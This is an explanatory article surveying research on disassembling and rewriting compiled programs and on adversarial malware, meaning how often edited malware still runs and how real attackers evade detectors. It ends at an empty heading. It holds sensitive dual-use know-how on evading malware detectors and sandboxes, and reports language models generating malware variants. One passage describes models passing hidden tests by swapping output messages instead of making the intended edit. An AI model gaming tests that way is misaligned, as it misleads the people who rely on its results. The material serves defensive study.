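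Suppose a geography quiz program stores a country's population as 4,198,400, which is 0x401000 in base 16. Suppose the program also has a function at address 0x401000 and stores that address so its menu can call the function. The file then contains the bytes 00 10 40 00 twice, once as a population and once as an address.

If someone inserts 16 bytes before the function, the function moves to 0x401010. The stored address must then rise by 16, or the menu will call the inserted bytes instead of the function. The population must stay the same. If the edit raises it too, the figure will be 16 too high, and nobody will notice until the quiz displays it.

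Machine code does not mark the difference between the two kinds of number, as Flores-Montoya and Schulte (2019) explain in *Datalog Disassembly*. Their tool, Ddisasm, collects evidence from how the program uses each number, weights each piece of evidence, and picks the interpretation with the higher total. This often works but is not guaranteed to.

The difference was explicit while the program was being built. A compiler can't yet determine most final addresses, so it leaves blanks and attaches relocations, which are records of the blanks the linker must fill. According to Engel, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable*, these records often have no further use after linking, and the finished file then omits them.

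Storing distances instead of fixed addresses makes some references easier to recognise, but *Reassembly is Hard* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows that it doesn't do so in every case. One difficulty is the jump table, a list a program uses to choose which code to run next, for example after the user picks a menu item. In an example from Engel and colleagues, a table contains the numbers −16 and −8, which are the distances in bytes from the table back to two pieces of code. Inserting three bytes between those two pieces changes the first distance to −19 but leaves the second at −8. Without knowing how the program uses the stored −16, an editor can't tell whether it is a distance that needs updating or other data, such as a temperature.

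Instructions and data can look alike too. *On The Decidability Of Disassembling Binaries* (Engel, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2024) gives an example in which a program jumps over a single data byte, 00, to the bytes 48 29 D8, which subtract one register from another. A disassembler that decodes the bytes in order, without following the jump, reads 00 48 29 as an instruction that changes a byte in memory, then reads D8 and the byte after it as a division.

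A disassembler that follows the jump decodes the subtraction correctly. But the next instruction jumps to the address the subtraction produced, so the disassembler must work out the possible results before it can continue. Programs contain many such computed jumps. Even an ordinary function return is one, because its destination depends on which code called the function.

Developers also commonly strip function names from a file before release, which removes the list of where each function begins. Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020) examined nine disassemblers on 3,788 files in *SoK* and found that following known jumps alone missed 49.35% of the code on average. The tools therefore also use rules of thumb, such as searching for instructions that compilers typically place at the start of a function. That rule increased the amount of code found by 31.55%, but a rule based on common patterns can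 be wrong about any particular file.

### When separating code from data is decidable

A byte is an instruction only if the program can execute it, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. For any program M and input w, we can build a program that runs M on w and then executes the six-byte function that returns 5. The function's bytes are instructions if M stops, but effectively data if M runs forever, because the program never reaches them. An algorithm that could always separate code from data would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. If the program instead uses a stored number as an address only after M stops, the same argument shows that no algorithm can always identify addresses.

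Yet a computer can easily decode a file from every byte position and list all the results. In a 2024 paper, Engel and colleagues reconcile the two facts by asking what people want to do with the disassembled program. They prove five theorems about when disassembly is decidable, all checked in the proof assistant Isabelle.

| Use of the disassembled program | Conditions on the original program | Extra information needed |
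|---|---|---|
| Run and debug it | It never changes its own instructions | None |
| Check everything that could run | The same | A list that includes every address it could execute |
| Trace its possible paths | The same | A list that includes every possible step from one address to the next |
| Replace instructions in place | It also never jumps into the middle of an instruction or reads its instructions as data | None |
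| Move whole sections | All of these, and it behaves the same wherever it loads | A list that includes every possible step from one address to the next |

Replacing an instruction in place therefore requires less information than moving code. But the theorem guarantees only that the other instructions keep their meaning, and the editor still has to choose the right replacement. A program that calculates a checksum of its own instructions in memory does not meet the theorem's conditions, because changing one instruction can affect what others do.

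The conditions can be hard to check, although some have simple safeguards. For example, a program can't overwrite its own instructions if no part of memory is both writable and executable. It is harder to make the lists both complete and precise. A list of every address is complete, but too imprecise for most uses.

*No Bit Left Behind* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the overhead of translating every possible decoding of a program. Its tool, Mirrorball, decodes the program from every byte position and translates all the results into a new program. Whenever the original would make a computed jump, the new program looks up the old address in a table and runs the matching translation. A stored value such as 0x401000 can therefore stay unchanged even if it might be a population figure, because the new program converts it only when using it as a jump address.

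All 12 programs in a standard benchmark set produced the right output after Mirrorball processed them, but on average their files grew about 74-fold and the programs ran 3.74 times slower. Huang and colleagues describe this as a deliberate negative result and do not recommend the method for practical use. Mirrorball also can't handle programs that generate new instructions as they run, and the prototype excludes programs with several threads.

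### Keeping the compiler's answers in the file

Engel and colleagues (2026) instead propose saving the missing information when the program is built. Their build process adds a section to the file that records where the instructions are, which numbers are addresses or distances between addresses, where functions begin and end, and how the program divides its memory among variables. A disassembler can then look up this information. The section leaves out variable names and most other information that would help someone reconstruct readable source code, so companies could use it without publishing their code.

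Engel and colleagues tested the format on 198 C and C++ programs from LLVM's test suite. All 198 passed their tests with the extra section in place. The team then disassembled each file, using only the file and its new section, and built another executable from the result. 197 of these rebuilt programs passed.

The one failure happened because linkers can save space by overlapping data. If a program contains both "Hello World" and "World", the linker can store only the longer text and use the end of it for the shorter one. In the failed program, the linker had overlapped a stored address with an ordinary number. Rebuilding the program moved its contents to different addresses, so the shared bytes could no longer hold both the correct address and the original number.

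The section made files 27% larger on average, compared with 158% for standard debugging information, and compilation took 57% longer. Running times did not change measurably. The team also ran automated tests on larger applications, including web servers, and saw no differences in behaviour. These results are strong evidence for ordinary compiled programs, but they rest on tests with chosen inputs, and the rebuilt programs contained no new features. The format does not cover hand-written assembly code. The experiments used Linux files, although Engel and colleagues expect the same approach to work for Windows. Since the section must be created during compilation, it can't help with files that already exist.

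### Ten tools asked to change nothing

Binary rewriting tools have to work with existing files. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of x86-64 Binary Rewriters* (Schulte, Brown and Folts, 2022) compared ten of these tools on 3,344 program variants. The variants came from compiling one trivial program and 34 real ones, such as web servers and chat clients, in many different ways.

Each tool had two tasks. The first was to take a program apart and rebuild it without changing anything. The rebuilt program then had to pass a very simple test, such as displaying its help text. The second was to add instructions throughout the program that record which parts run, which helps testers search for bugs. The modified program then had to run correctly with the testing software.

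| Tool | Unchanged program passes the simple test | Program with added instructions works |
|---|---|---|
| Zipr | 100% | 48.1% |
| Ddisasm | 85.9% | 70.2% |
| E9Patch | 78.3% | 36.2% |
| Reopt | 33.9% | 0% |
| Egalito | 29.4% | 0% |
| Rev.ng | 23.5% | 0% |
| Multiverse | 10.8% | Not supported |
| RetroWrite | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Uroboros | 2.9% | 0% |
| McToll | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The tools' success rates when making no changes thus ranged from 0.9% to 100%. McToll succeeded only on versions of the trivial program, which prints "Hello World!". Some tools had narrow requirements. RetroWrite, for example, works only on files that can load at any address and that still contain their function names, which rules out much commercial software.

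The first task, rebuilding a program without adding code, makes the tools look better than they are. If nothing moves, a tool can mistake an address for an ordinary number without doing any harm, because the old address, such as 0x401000 in the geography quiz, still leads to the right function. The mistake matters only after someone inserts code. Some tools also reuse pieces of the original program when their analysis fails. Zipr's rebuilt versions of all 3,344 variants passed the simple test, but fewer than half worked after it added instructions.

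Displaying a help text is also weak evidence that the rest of a program works. Schulte and colleagues ran full test suites on the rebuilt versions of three programs. They report in the text that 258 of the 395 versions that had passed the simple test also passed the full suite, but the counts in their table add up to 380 of 526. By either count, more than a quarter failed. All 30 versions of the web server lighttpd that Ddisasm rebuilt passed the simple test but failed the full suite. A few failures did not come from the tools, since four of the 30 original versions of the database redis also failed.

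The best tools' scores may also be somewhat inflated, because Schulte and colleagues shared their programs and early results with the tools' developers, and the teams behind Zipr and Ddisasm fixed specific failures. Schulte and colleagues conclude that rewriting is practical for many programs that developers have considered, but impossible in general.

Newer studies find the same kinds of mistake. Kim and colleagues tested tools that turn a compiled file back into assembly code with labels in place of addresses. They compared the tools' output for 14,688 files with the compilers' own assembly code. Every tool made errors in identifying which numbers were addresses or what the addresses referred to.

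In *PeAR*, Charles, Oslington and colleagues (2026) used five tools to add test-recording instructions to 25 programs. The tools succeeded on 23, 22, 22, 15 and 2 of them. Their own tool, also called PeAR, succeeded on 22 but needed manual hints for two programs. It had mistaken tables of data for code in curl, which transfers files over the internet, and an ordinary number for an address in an image library.

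The tool with 23 successes builds on Zipr, and PeAR builds on Ddisasm. Comparing the success rates of 92% and 88% with the 48.1% and 70.2% of 2022 does not show how much the tools have improved, because the earlier study compiled its programs in many more ways, including with an Intel compiler that mixes data into the code.

### Small edits that move nothing

An edit that overwrites a few bytes and leaves everything else in place avoids many of these difficulties. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether language models can make such edits directly. Six models each received a small executable file, written out as ones and zeros, and a request such as changing a threshold from 56 to 84. They had one attempt and no tools. Hidden tests then checked both the new behaviour and the behaviour that was supposed to stay the same.

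Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 491 of 500 attempts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 238, or in 490 when the prompt included a disassembler's listing of the instructions. The other four models failed most of the time even with the listing. The disassembler prints each instruction's bytes in the reverse of their order in the file, and many of these four models' edits copied the bytes without reversing them.

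Models could pass the tests without making the edit a programmer would have made. In one task, a program printed one of two messages depending on whether one number was divisible by another, and models were asked to reverse this. Some swapped the two messages instead of changing the instruction that chose between them. The output was correct, which may be enough for a program this small. In a larger program that used the messages elsewhere, the same edit could cause a new error.

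The files were about 1,500 bytes long, came from 10 to 15 lines of C plus a short start-up routine, and contained no library code. Every task had a solution that kept the file the same length, and the compiler settings left unused space after many functions. Chacón Sartori limits the conclusions to files of this size, but at that size the undecidability of disassembly did not prevent correct edits.

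### Malware that resists analysis

These experiments used ordinary software, mostly for Linux, whereas the best-studied malware is for Windows. Malware authors also have reasons to make their files hard to take apart. A packed program restores its real instructions only at launch, so it fails the first condition in the table of theorems, and Mirrorball can't process it. Pang and colleagues excluded obfuscated programs, which are deliberately made hard to analyse. *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* (2026) notes that a translator can go wrong on obfuscated or hand-written code if it uses rules of thumb to find the destinations of computed jumps.

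This suggests that rewriting tools would do worse on malware, but one result from Schulte and colleagues is evidence against that. Their collection included 244 variants from a compiler that obfuscates programs, and most of the tools did better on these than on the whole collection. Ddisasm's success rate with added instructions was 85.2% on the variants, compared with 70.2% overall. Schulte and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the programs this compiler could handle may have been easier to rewrite. The variants also represent only one set of obfuscation methods, so the result provides little evidence about packed files.

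The failure rates for ordinary software are therefore a poor guide to how often edits break malware. They also apply to someone who has only the finished file. An author with the source code can change it and recompile, and the compiler recalculates all the addresses.

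## How often edited programs stop working

To find out how often edits break malware, researchers have to run the edited files and compare them with the originals. Early studies often skipped this step because the researchers had chosen edits they expected to be harmless. Later studies measured the functional rate, the share of edited programs that pass a stated test of unchanged behaviour. Their results range from 0% to 100%, depending on the attack, the software that made the edits, and the test.

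### Edits that researchers expected to be safe

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to choose edits to Windows malware until a detector stopped flagging the file. They allowed only edits that should not change the malware's behaviour, which they called "functional by construction". They then took ten altered files that had evaded the detector and ran them in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), where only eight worked properly.

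Ten files are too few for a precise estimate. Eight of them still worked after editing, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the share of all altered files that work. The two failures cast serious doubt on the assumption that such edits are always safe, but they don't show whether failures are rare or affect half the files. The check was also limited, since a file can run properly and still do something different from the original.

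Anderson and colleagues asked the developers of their file-editing library what had gone wrong. The edits followed the usual rules of the Windows file format, but real programs don't always follow those rules. Some instructions in PuTTY, a harmless program for logging in to remote computers, depend on its table of library functions, so software that rebuilds the table would also have to correct those instructions. Malware may even break the rules on purpose, and an editing tool that expects a valid file can then misread it before changing anything.

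Many other researchers had relied on the same assumption. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven earlier attacks and classifies seven of them, including the one by Anderson and colleagues, as never verified by experiment. Three of the others were checked in a sandbox and the fourth by hand. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) concluded that most attacks still failed to preserve what the malware did, and described running every altered file in a sandbox as inefficient and unrealistic.

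### One kind of edit, four very different results

Kozák and colleagues tested the edits before using them in an attack. They used 100 harmless programs from a new installation of Windows 10 rather than malware, because malware may behave differently when it detects a sandbox. They made one edit at a time, and for each edit they recorded the original and edited programs three times each.

They compared four pieces of editing software, including the one that Anderson's team had released. All four could add a section to a file, but depending on the software, 4, 75, 85 or 98 out of 100 programs still worked afterwards. Chance can't explain a spread this wide, because the exact 95% interval is about 1% to 10% for 4 out of 100 and about 93% to 99.8% for 98 out of 100. After another kind of edit, at least 99 programs still worked whichever software made it. After a third kind, which three of the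 four offered, at most 66 still worked.

The name of an edit is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe. Two tools can both "add a section" but change the rest of the file differently, and one may get an address wrong. The results come from particular versions of the software used on particular programs, so they don't show that one tool is generally better than another.

The test compared three kinds of information from the sandbox: calls to Windows functions, the processes the program started, and matches with its list of known behaviour patterns. Each counted as unchanged if it agreed at least 95% with a recording of the original program. An edited program passed if at least two of the three were unchanged. Kozák and colleagues chose the 5% margin to allow for ordinary variation between runs, and partly so that every unedited program would reliably match itself.

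A percentage doesn't show which actions are missing. Suppose the adding program makes 200 recorded calls and uses one of them to save the sum. An edit that removes this call changes only 0.5% of the list, so the program passes even though it no longer saves the sum. The two-out-of-three rule is more lenient still, because a program could pass with a completely different list of calls if the other two kinds of information matched.

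The pseudo-code that Kozák and colleagues published sets a looser test than the one they describe. It adds up the matches across all three recordings of the edited program and accepts a total of two. A program could therefore pass if only its processes matched, and only in two recordings. If their software worked this way, some of the published counts may be too high.

Tests of single edits also don't show how often programs still work after many edits. If an edit left 98% of files working, and each further edit carried the same independent risk, about 82% would still work after ten edits and 36% after fifty. The real figures could be much higher, because a program that works after one edit may well work after the same kind of edit is repeated, or lower if edits interfere with each other.

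Kozák and colleagues let their attack make up to 50 edits, and reported that 53.84% of the malware in their test set evaded the detector. They did not check whether the edited files still worked. One of the edits available to the attack had left only 66 of 100 harmless programs working, so some of the files that evaded the detector were probably broken.

### Apps that install but do not run

Some researchers still infer that a file works from its structure. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that attacks preserved functionality, on the grounds that 87% to 96% of files passed checks of features such as their sections and lists of imported functions. These checks can detect a damaged file, but not a change in behaviour.

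Tests that involve the operating system can detect more. If the adding program were an Android app, four common tests would compare as follows:

| Test | Fault it can detect | Faulty adding app that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Check the file's structure | A damaged header or list | One that crashes when it opens |
| Install the app | A package that Android rejects | One that crashes when it opens |
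| Open the app and look for crashes | A fatal error during the test | One that multiplies instead of adding |
| Compare recorded actions | A missing call to a monitored function | One that makes the same calls but displays the wrong sum |

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) applied the last three tests to altered Android malware. None of the ten earlier attacks it reviewed had been tested by comparing recorded actions. Some researchers had only rebuilt or installed the altered apps. Others had opened them and looked for crashes or expected messages, often by hand and on only a few apps.

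Scano and colleagues ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes, while software worked through the app's screens in a consistent order. They recorded fatal errors and calls to selected Android functions, such as those for storing data or using the network. An altered app passed if it had no fatal error, called every monitored function the original had called, and did not run code that the attack had added only to mislead the detector.

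They tested their own attack, DroidBreaker, and three earlier ones: the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues published with their account of the problem space, ADE (2020), and AdvDroidZero (2023).

| Attack | Passed installation tests | Ran without a fatal error | Also matched in recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
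| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The published software for the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues at first produced only 4 apps from 100. After Scano and colleagues repaired one fault, it produced all 100. Every app passed the installation tests, which alone would have given a functional rate of 100%. But when they opened 50 of the apps, none ran, because Android rejected some of the added code at start-up.

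A second repair got all 50 apps running. Scano and colleagues report in a table that 32 of them performed the same recorded actions as the originals, but the number is 38 in the text, so the functional rate is either 64% or 76%. Either way, at least a dozen apps ran without crashing but failed to make some call that the original had made. Scano and colleagues attribute this to the added code, which affected how the app ran even though the attack had not changed the app's own code.

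These results show that researchers who reuse published attack software can't assume that the original functional rate still applies. Scano and colleagues found that the attack was very sensitive to the versions of the Android development tools, which had changed since Pierazzi and colleagues first tested it. The results therefore don't show that the attack failed in the original tests.

ADE produced no usable apps from the new collection of malware, so Scano and colleagues tested 50 altered apps that ADE's creators had released. Thirty crashed, and another 12 ran without a fatal error but did not match the originals. The remaining 8 (16%) ran and matched the originals.

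DroidBreaker's success rate of 46 out of 50 has an exact 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 98%. Two of its four failures also occurred when Scano and colleagues took the original apps apart and rebuilt them unchanged, so the particular edits did not cause those failures. In the other two cases, the recording software could not follow all of the app's calls, so the apps may have worked.

Two of these four apps can't survive rebuilding, so they should be left out when measuring whether the edits caused damage. They should still count as failures when measuring how many finished files work, because an attacker would also have to rebuild them. The results for the other two apps are unknown, and Scano and colleagues counted them as failures.

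The test checks only whether the app called each monitored function, so it can miss an app that calls the right function with the wrong data. Four minutes may also be too short to reach a rare action. Scano and colleagues appear to have run each version only once, which doesn't account for variation between runs. They left out packed apps to avoid unrelated crashes, so the results may not apply to packed malware.

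### How broken files inflate success rates

Researchers usually report an attack's success rate as the share of altered files that the detector classifies as harmless. This rate counts broken files as successes, although an attacker needs a file that both evades the detector and works. A file that does nothing may also be easier to disguise.

In one experiment by Scano and colleagues, AdvDroidZero evaded a detector with 84% of the apps. Only 28 of 50 altered apps had passed the comparison of recorded actions, a functional rate of 56%. Scano and colleagues multiplied the two rates and reported an adjusted success rate of 48%, although 84% × 56% is 47%. The same adjustment lowered DroidBreaker's rate in that experiment from 94% to 86%.

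Multiplying the evasion rate by the share of apps that still work gives the share that do both only if broken apps are equally common among those that evade the detector and those that don't. If 84 of 100 apps evade it and 56 work, the number that do both could be anything from 40 to 56. If an attack changes some apps more than others, the heavily changed apps might be more likely both to evade detection and to break. Checking each evading app would avoid this uncertainty, but it takes much longer.

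The adjusted 48% may still be too high. Only 66 of 100 AdvDroidZero apps passed the installation tests, yet 42 of the 50 apps in the next test ran without a fatal error, so those 50 were probably drawn from the 66 that passed. If so, about 37% of all attempts produced a working app (66% × 56%). Whether this lowers the 48% depends on whether the original 84% already counted apps that failed to build or install as unsuccessful.

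An attack with a lower evasion rate can therefore produce more working, undetected files. If a file's chance of evading the detector is independent of its chance of still working, an attack that evades the detector 90% of the time but leaves 40% of files working yields about 36 working, undetected files per 100. One that evades it 60% of the time and leaves 90% working yields about 54.

### Comparing recordings when malware varies

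Two studies of Windows malware allowed in different ways for the variation between runs of the same program.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) compares the order in which the original and edited programs call Windows functions in a sandbox. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of calls into the other, then divides that count by the length of the longer list to get a distance. If the original makes 90 calls and the edited version makes the same 90 in the same order plus ten others, the distance is 10 out of 100, or 0.1.

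The researchers ran each unedited program twice and measured the distance between the two recordings to decide how much difference to accept. They set the limit at the 99.5th percentile of these distances, so about one unedited program in 200 would fail. They tested a random tenth of the altered malware that had evaded each detector. Between 91.7% and 93.5% of the files from their own attack passed, depending on the detector and its threshold. For an earlier attack, the range was 39.2% to 50.8%.

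The same test gave very different rates for the two attacks, so its leniency can't by itself explain the difference, although it may affect both figures. The researchers inspected failures by hand and traced some to malware that stored data after the end of the official Windows format, and others to code that did not follow the usual conventions for calling functions. Anderson and colleagues had suspected irregularities of this kind six years earlier.

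The most erratic programs determine the single limit used for every program, so a program that normally does exactly the same thing each time could lose a good deal of its behaviour and still pass. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't guarantee the same behaviour in every environment.

In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that mislead dynamic detectors by making malware take extra actions, so their test of whether edited malware kept its original behavior had to allow additions. They ran each original five times and listed the actions it took every time. They also ran the edited version five times and listed every action it took in any run. The edited version passed if its list included everything on the original's list.

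By this test, 89% of the altered malware kept its behaviour. An earlier attack of the same kind had a reported rate of 100%, but its researchers had not run the files repeatedly. Digregorio and colleagues give no sample size with the 89%, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

They call 89% a lower bound, because some of the failures may have been ordinary variation. For any single action, this is unlikely if the runs are independent. Suppose an action occurs with probability p in each run, whether or not anyone has edited the program. The test wrongly blames the edit if the action appears in all five original runs and in none of the five edited ones, which has probability

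p⁵ × (1 − p)⁵.

This probability is highest when p is one half, at 1 in 1,024. But a program with hundreds of variable actions has more chances to fail in this way. The runs may also not be independent, for example if a server that the malware contacts goes offline between the two sets of recordings.

The test can also miss real damage, which would make the true rate lower than 89%. It doesn't check actions that the original took in only some of its runs, and it counts an action as preserved if the edited version takes it even once. If an edit makes an action fail four times out of five, the action will still appear at least once in five runs about 67% of the time. Because the test can err in either direction, 89% is an estimate rather than a guaranteed minimum.

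### Variants written by language models

A language model can also rewrite malware's source code, which avoids many of the difficulties of editing a compiled file. But the model may change what the code does, and the compiler will accept a wrong calculation that follows the rules of the programming language.

*Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced 400 variants of four kinds of malware. The survey reports that 211 (53%) compiled into working programs. Compiling is a weak test of whether a variant still does what the original did, because the compiler does not compare the two.

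*LLMalMorph* (2025) compares the behaviour of edited programs with that of the originals. The researchers used Codestral-22B, a fairly small open-weight model from 2024, to produce 618 variants of ten Windows programs. They recorded each variant's calls to Windows functions and found the longest series of calls that also appeared in the original's recording in the same order. A variant passed if this series was at least 96% as long as the original's full list.

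For example, suppose the original adding program makes four calls: open a file, read two numbers, write the sum and close the file. A variant that makes the other three calls in the same order but never writes the sum would score 75%, because the longest shared series has three calls. Extra calls between those three would not change the score. If the original made 200 calls, a variant could miss up to eight of them and still pass, even if those calls mattered.

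The functional rates of the ten programs ranged from about 20% to 86% and averaged 52%. The researchers emphasise the four programs with rates of at least 66%, but the other six had rates between 20% and 56%. These percentages cover only variants flagged by fewer antivirus products than the original on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many products, so they don't show how often the model's rewrites worked overall.

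The percentages also leave out errors that the researchers had already corrected. When a variant did not compile, one of them repaired it by hand. This took 13.67 hours in total, or about 1.3 minutes per variant. The repairs were meant to leave the logic of the model's code unchanged, but without them some variants would not have been tested.

Treating the 618 variants as independent trials would exaggerate the evidence. The researchers had the model rewrite a program one function at a time, and each variant in a series kept the earlier rewrites. If the model broke the second function, the third and fourth variants could fail for the same reason. Ten programs are also too few to show what is typical of malware.

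The test could also reject correct variants. A program can often achieve the same result through a different Windows function, and the original call would then be missing from the recording. This is a bigger problem for rewritten source code than for edits meant to keep all the original calls.

Newer models would probably do better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and Codestral-22B, which are old enough that their rates are poor evidence of what current models can do. Claude Opus 5.5 had a high success rate with small executable files, but that task was much simpler than rewriting a large program, so the result doesn't predict how well it would do with malware.

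### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These studies measured different things, so an average failure rate for edited malware would depend mainly on the choice of studies.

| Study | Files tested | What counted as working | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 10 altered malware files | The file ran properly | 80% |
| Kozák and colleagues | 100 harmless programs, with one edit each | At least 95% agreement on two of three kinds of information | 4% to 98% for adding a section |
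| *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* | A tenth of the malware that evaded each detector | No more difference than nearly all unedited programs show between runs | 39% to 51% for one attack, 92% to 93% for another |
| Digregorio and colleagues | Altered malware, number not given | Every action that the original took in all five runs | 89% |
| Scano and colleagues | Usually 50 altered Android apps per attack | No crash, and every monitored function that the original called | 0% to 92% |
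| *LLMalMorph* | Less-detected variants of ten programs | At least 96% of the original's calls, in order | 20% to 86% per program |

The choice of test alone can shift the functional rate across most of the range. For ADE, the rate was 100% by the installation test, 40% by the crash test and 16% by the comparison of actions. If one study had reported only the 100% and another only the 16%, a reader might have thought that the attacks were very different.

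The choice of attack matters just as much. Scano and colleagues used the same test for ADE and DroidBreaker and found rates of 16% and 92%. Pooling the two sets of 50 apps would give 54%, which describes neither attack, and a larger sample would only make that average more precise.

The studies also selected their files differently. Researchers who compare programs in a sandbox tend to leave out those that don't run there. Kozák and colleagues tested ordinary Windows programs, which probably follow the format's rules more closely than malware does. Some of the other studies tested only files that had evaded a detector, and those may have undergone more or fewer changes than the rest.

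Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the test and the starting files are usually the same. They show that some attacks break far more files than others. But the highest rates for complete attacks, around 90%, all come from researchers who tested their own attack with a test they had also chosen. They could fix faults in their own software as they found them, while the older attacks they compared it with often had to run on newer systems than they were designed for. An independent team could separate the effects of the edits from those of the tools and the tests by testing all of these attacks on the same malware, running each file several times, and including a set of files rebuilt without changes.

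## What this means for attackers and defenders

Adversarial malware may be largely a laboratory problem, because so many edited files break, or it may be a realistic threat, because an attacker needs only one file that works. The failure rates in the previous section are consistent with both views. People who hold them disagree about how many failures an attacker can tolerate and how much an attacker gains by evading one detector.

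### Broken files, slow checks and missing variants

A search program that edits a file until a detector clears it may break the file in the process. Someone has to run the edited files to check, which takes far longer than scoring them with the detector. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) ran each program for 150 seconds, the least time they thought would capture its full behaviour. At that rate, one virtual machine can check 576 files a day, so an attack that tries 500 versions of one file would need about 21 hours to run each version once. One run each may not be enough, because behaviour varies between runs.

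In *Phantomware*, Antonino Rullo adds that there may be nothing to find. Let V(m) be the set of working variants of a malware file m, and let D be a detector. The variants that an attacker wants are

E(m, D) = {m′ in V(m) : D classifies m′ as harmless}.

E(m, D) may be empty. If D flags every file in V(m), no search can succeed. Rullo argues that even when E(m, D) has members, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every file, detector and method of attack.

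This rules out a guarantee of success, but it does not show that failure is common. A detector that flags every file leaves E(m, D) empty, but nobody would install it. If V(m) includes every program that behaves like m, it would be hard for a useful detector to flag all of V(m), because the reasoning behind Rice's theorem shows that any detector that does so must also flag some programs that never do what m does.

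Rullo's experiment suggests that empty sets are rare for a weak target. It applied 11 attack methods to 285 malware files, five from each of 57 families, against a version of the raw-byte network by Raff and colleagues. One method found no evasive version for 3.5% of the files, while another found none for 99%. All 11 together found none for only 1.7% of the files, or about five. These figures count any version that the detector cleared, whether or not it still worked.

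### Why an attacker can tolerate failures

An attacker can throw away the files that break. If half of all variants break, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts all fail with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about once in a thousand. A useful variant must also evade the detector. In an earlier example, 36 of every 100 variants did both. At that rate, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.64¹⁰, or about once in 87.

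The chance of complete failure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose that half of all malware files survive any of the available edits, while the other half check their own bytes and exit after any change. Half of the variants still break on average, but ten variants of one randomly chosen file either all work or all break, so all ten attempts fail half the time. An attacker with ten unrelated files could try one variant of each, which brings the chance of complete failure back to about one in a thousand.

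Checking also takes less work for an attacker than for a researcher. An attacker needs to run only the versions that have already evaded the detector, and can stop at the first one that works. Ten runs of 150 seconds take 25 minutes. A researcher who wants to measure how often edited files still work, or a company that wants training data, needs results for hundreds or thousands of files.

An attacker who can accept some failures doesn't need to prove that edited malware behaves the same as the original, and weak evidence is often enough. Ransomware that fails on three computers in ten still encrypts the files on the other seven, whereas a company that sells backup software has to care about a fault that affects one customer in a hundred.

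Some attackers have the source code and can recompile it instead of editing the finished file. Gimenez and colleagues point out, though, that criminals who rent malware from its developers may receive only the finished program. These criminals can add material to the file with existing tools, but they generally need the source code to remove a library function that the program uses.

Because edits can break malware, attackers need more effort to obtain each working variant, but they can still get one. Whether criminals find this worthwhile depends on what else they could do with the same effort.

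### What real attackers appear to do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that criminals use simpler methods. It contrasts the powerful algorithms in academic papers with "abundant real-world evidence" that actual attackers use simple tactics. Its six authors include researchers from Meta and from Norton, which sells antivirus software. Two of them, Hyrum Anderson and Fabio Pierazzi, had led studies of adversarial malware described earlier, so they knew the research they were criticizing.

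Much of that evidence concerns phishing, in which a fake web page tricks people into entering passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues released material that includes screenshots of 100 "evasive" phishing pages and an analysis of entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. A phishing page only has to look convincing to a visitor, and it has no machine instructions that a careless edit could break. If attackers keep to simple methods for pages like these, they have even less reason to attempt difficult edits to program files. The evidence does not measure how often they attempt such edits.

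Later papers repeat the conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that no concrete evidence exists of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. The practical reasons it gives are that outsiders can't see the detector's internals and that its owners don't set it up to answer outsiders' queries. According to the paper, attackers will probably prefer blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model.

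But an attacker can produce adversarial examples without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the best result and repeats. Several of the attacks on program files described earlier also work by trial and error. The finding about gradients therefore casts doubt on one way of searching for edits, and much less doubt on altered malware in general.

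Criminals can also rely on the sandbox checks described earlier, which don't depend on weaknesses in a model. The malware's author builds these checks in from the start, which avoids the risk of breaking a finished file by editing it. *An In-kernel Forensics Engine for Investigating Evasive Attacks* (2025) cites research that found such techniques in legitimate software too, though less often.

These papers from 2025 and 2026 repeat earlier findings or discuss what an attacker might do. None of them counts recent incidents, so they can't establish how common model-guided edits have become. Such incidents would be hard to count, because an investigator who finds an unusual section in a malware file can't easily tell whether a search program added it to fool a model, a packing tool left it there, or the malware's author put it there by hand. The EMBER2024 collection contains 6,315 malicious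 files that every antivirus product missed at first. These files prove that real malware evades detection, but they don't show how.

The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that criminals have simpler methods and appear to use them. This is a reason to expect little adversarial malware as long as those methods work. If defenders blocked them, altered files could become more attractive, and the failure rates reported so far would not rule out their use.

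### Evading one model and evading a complete product

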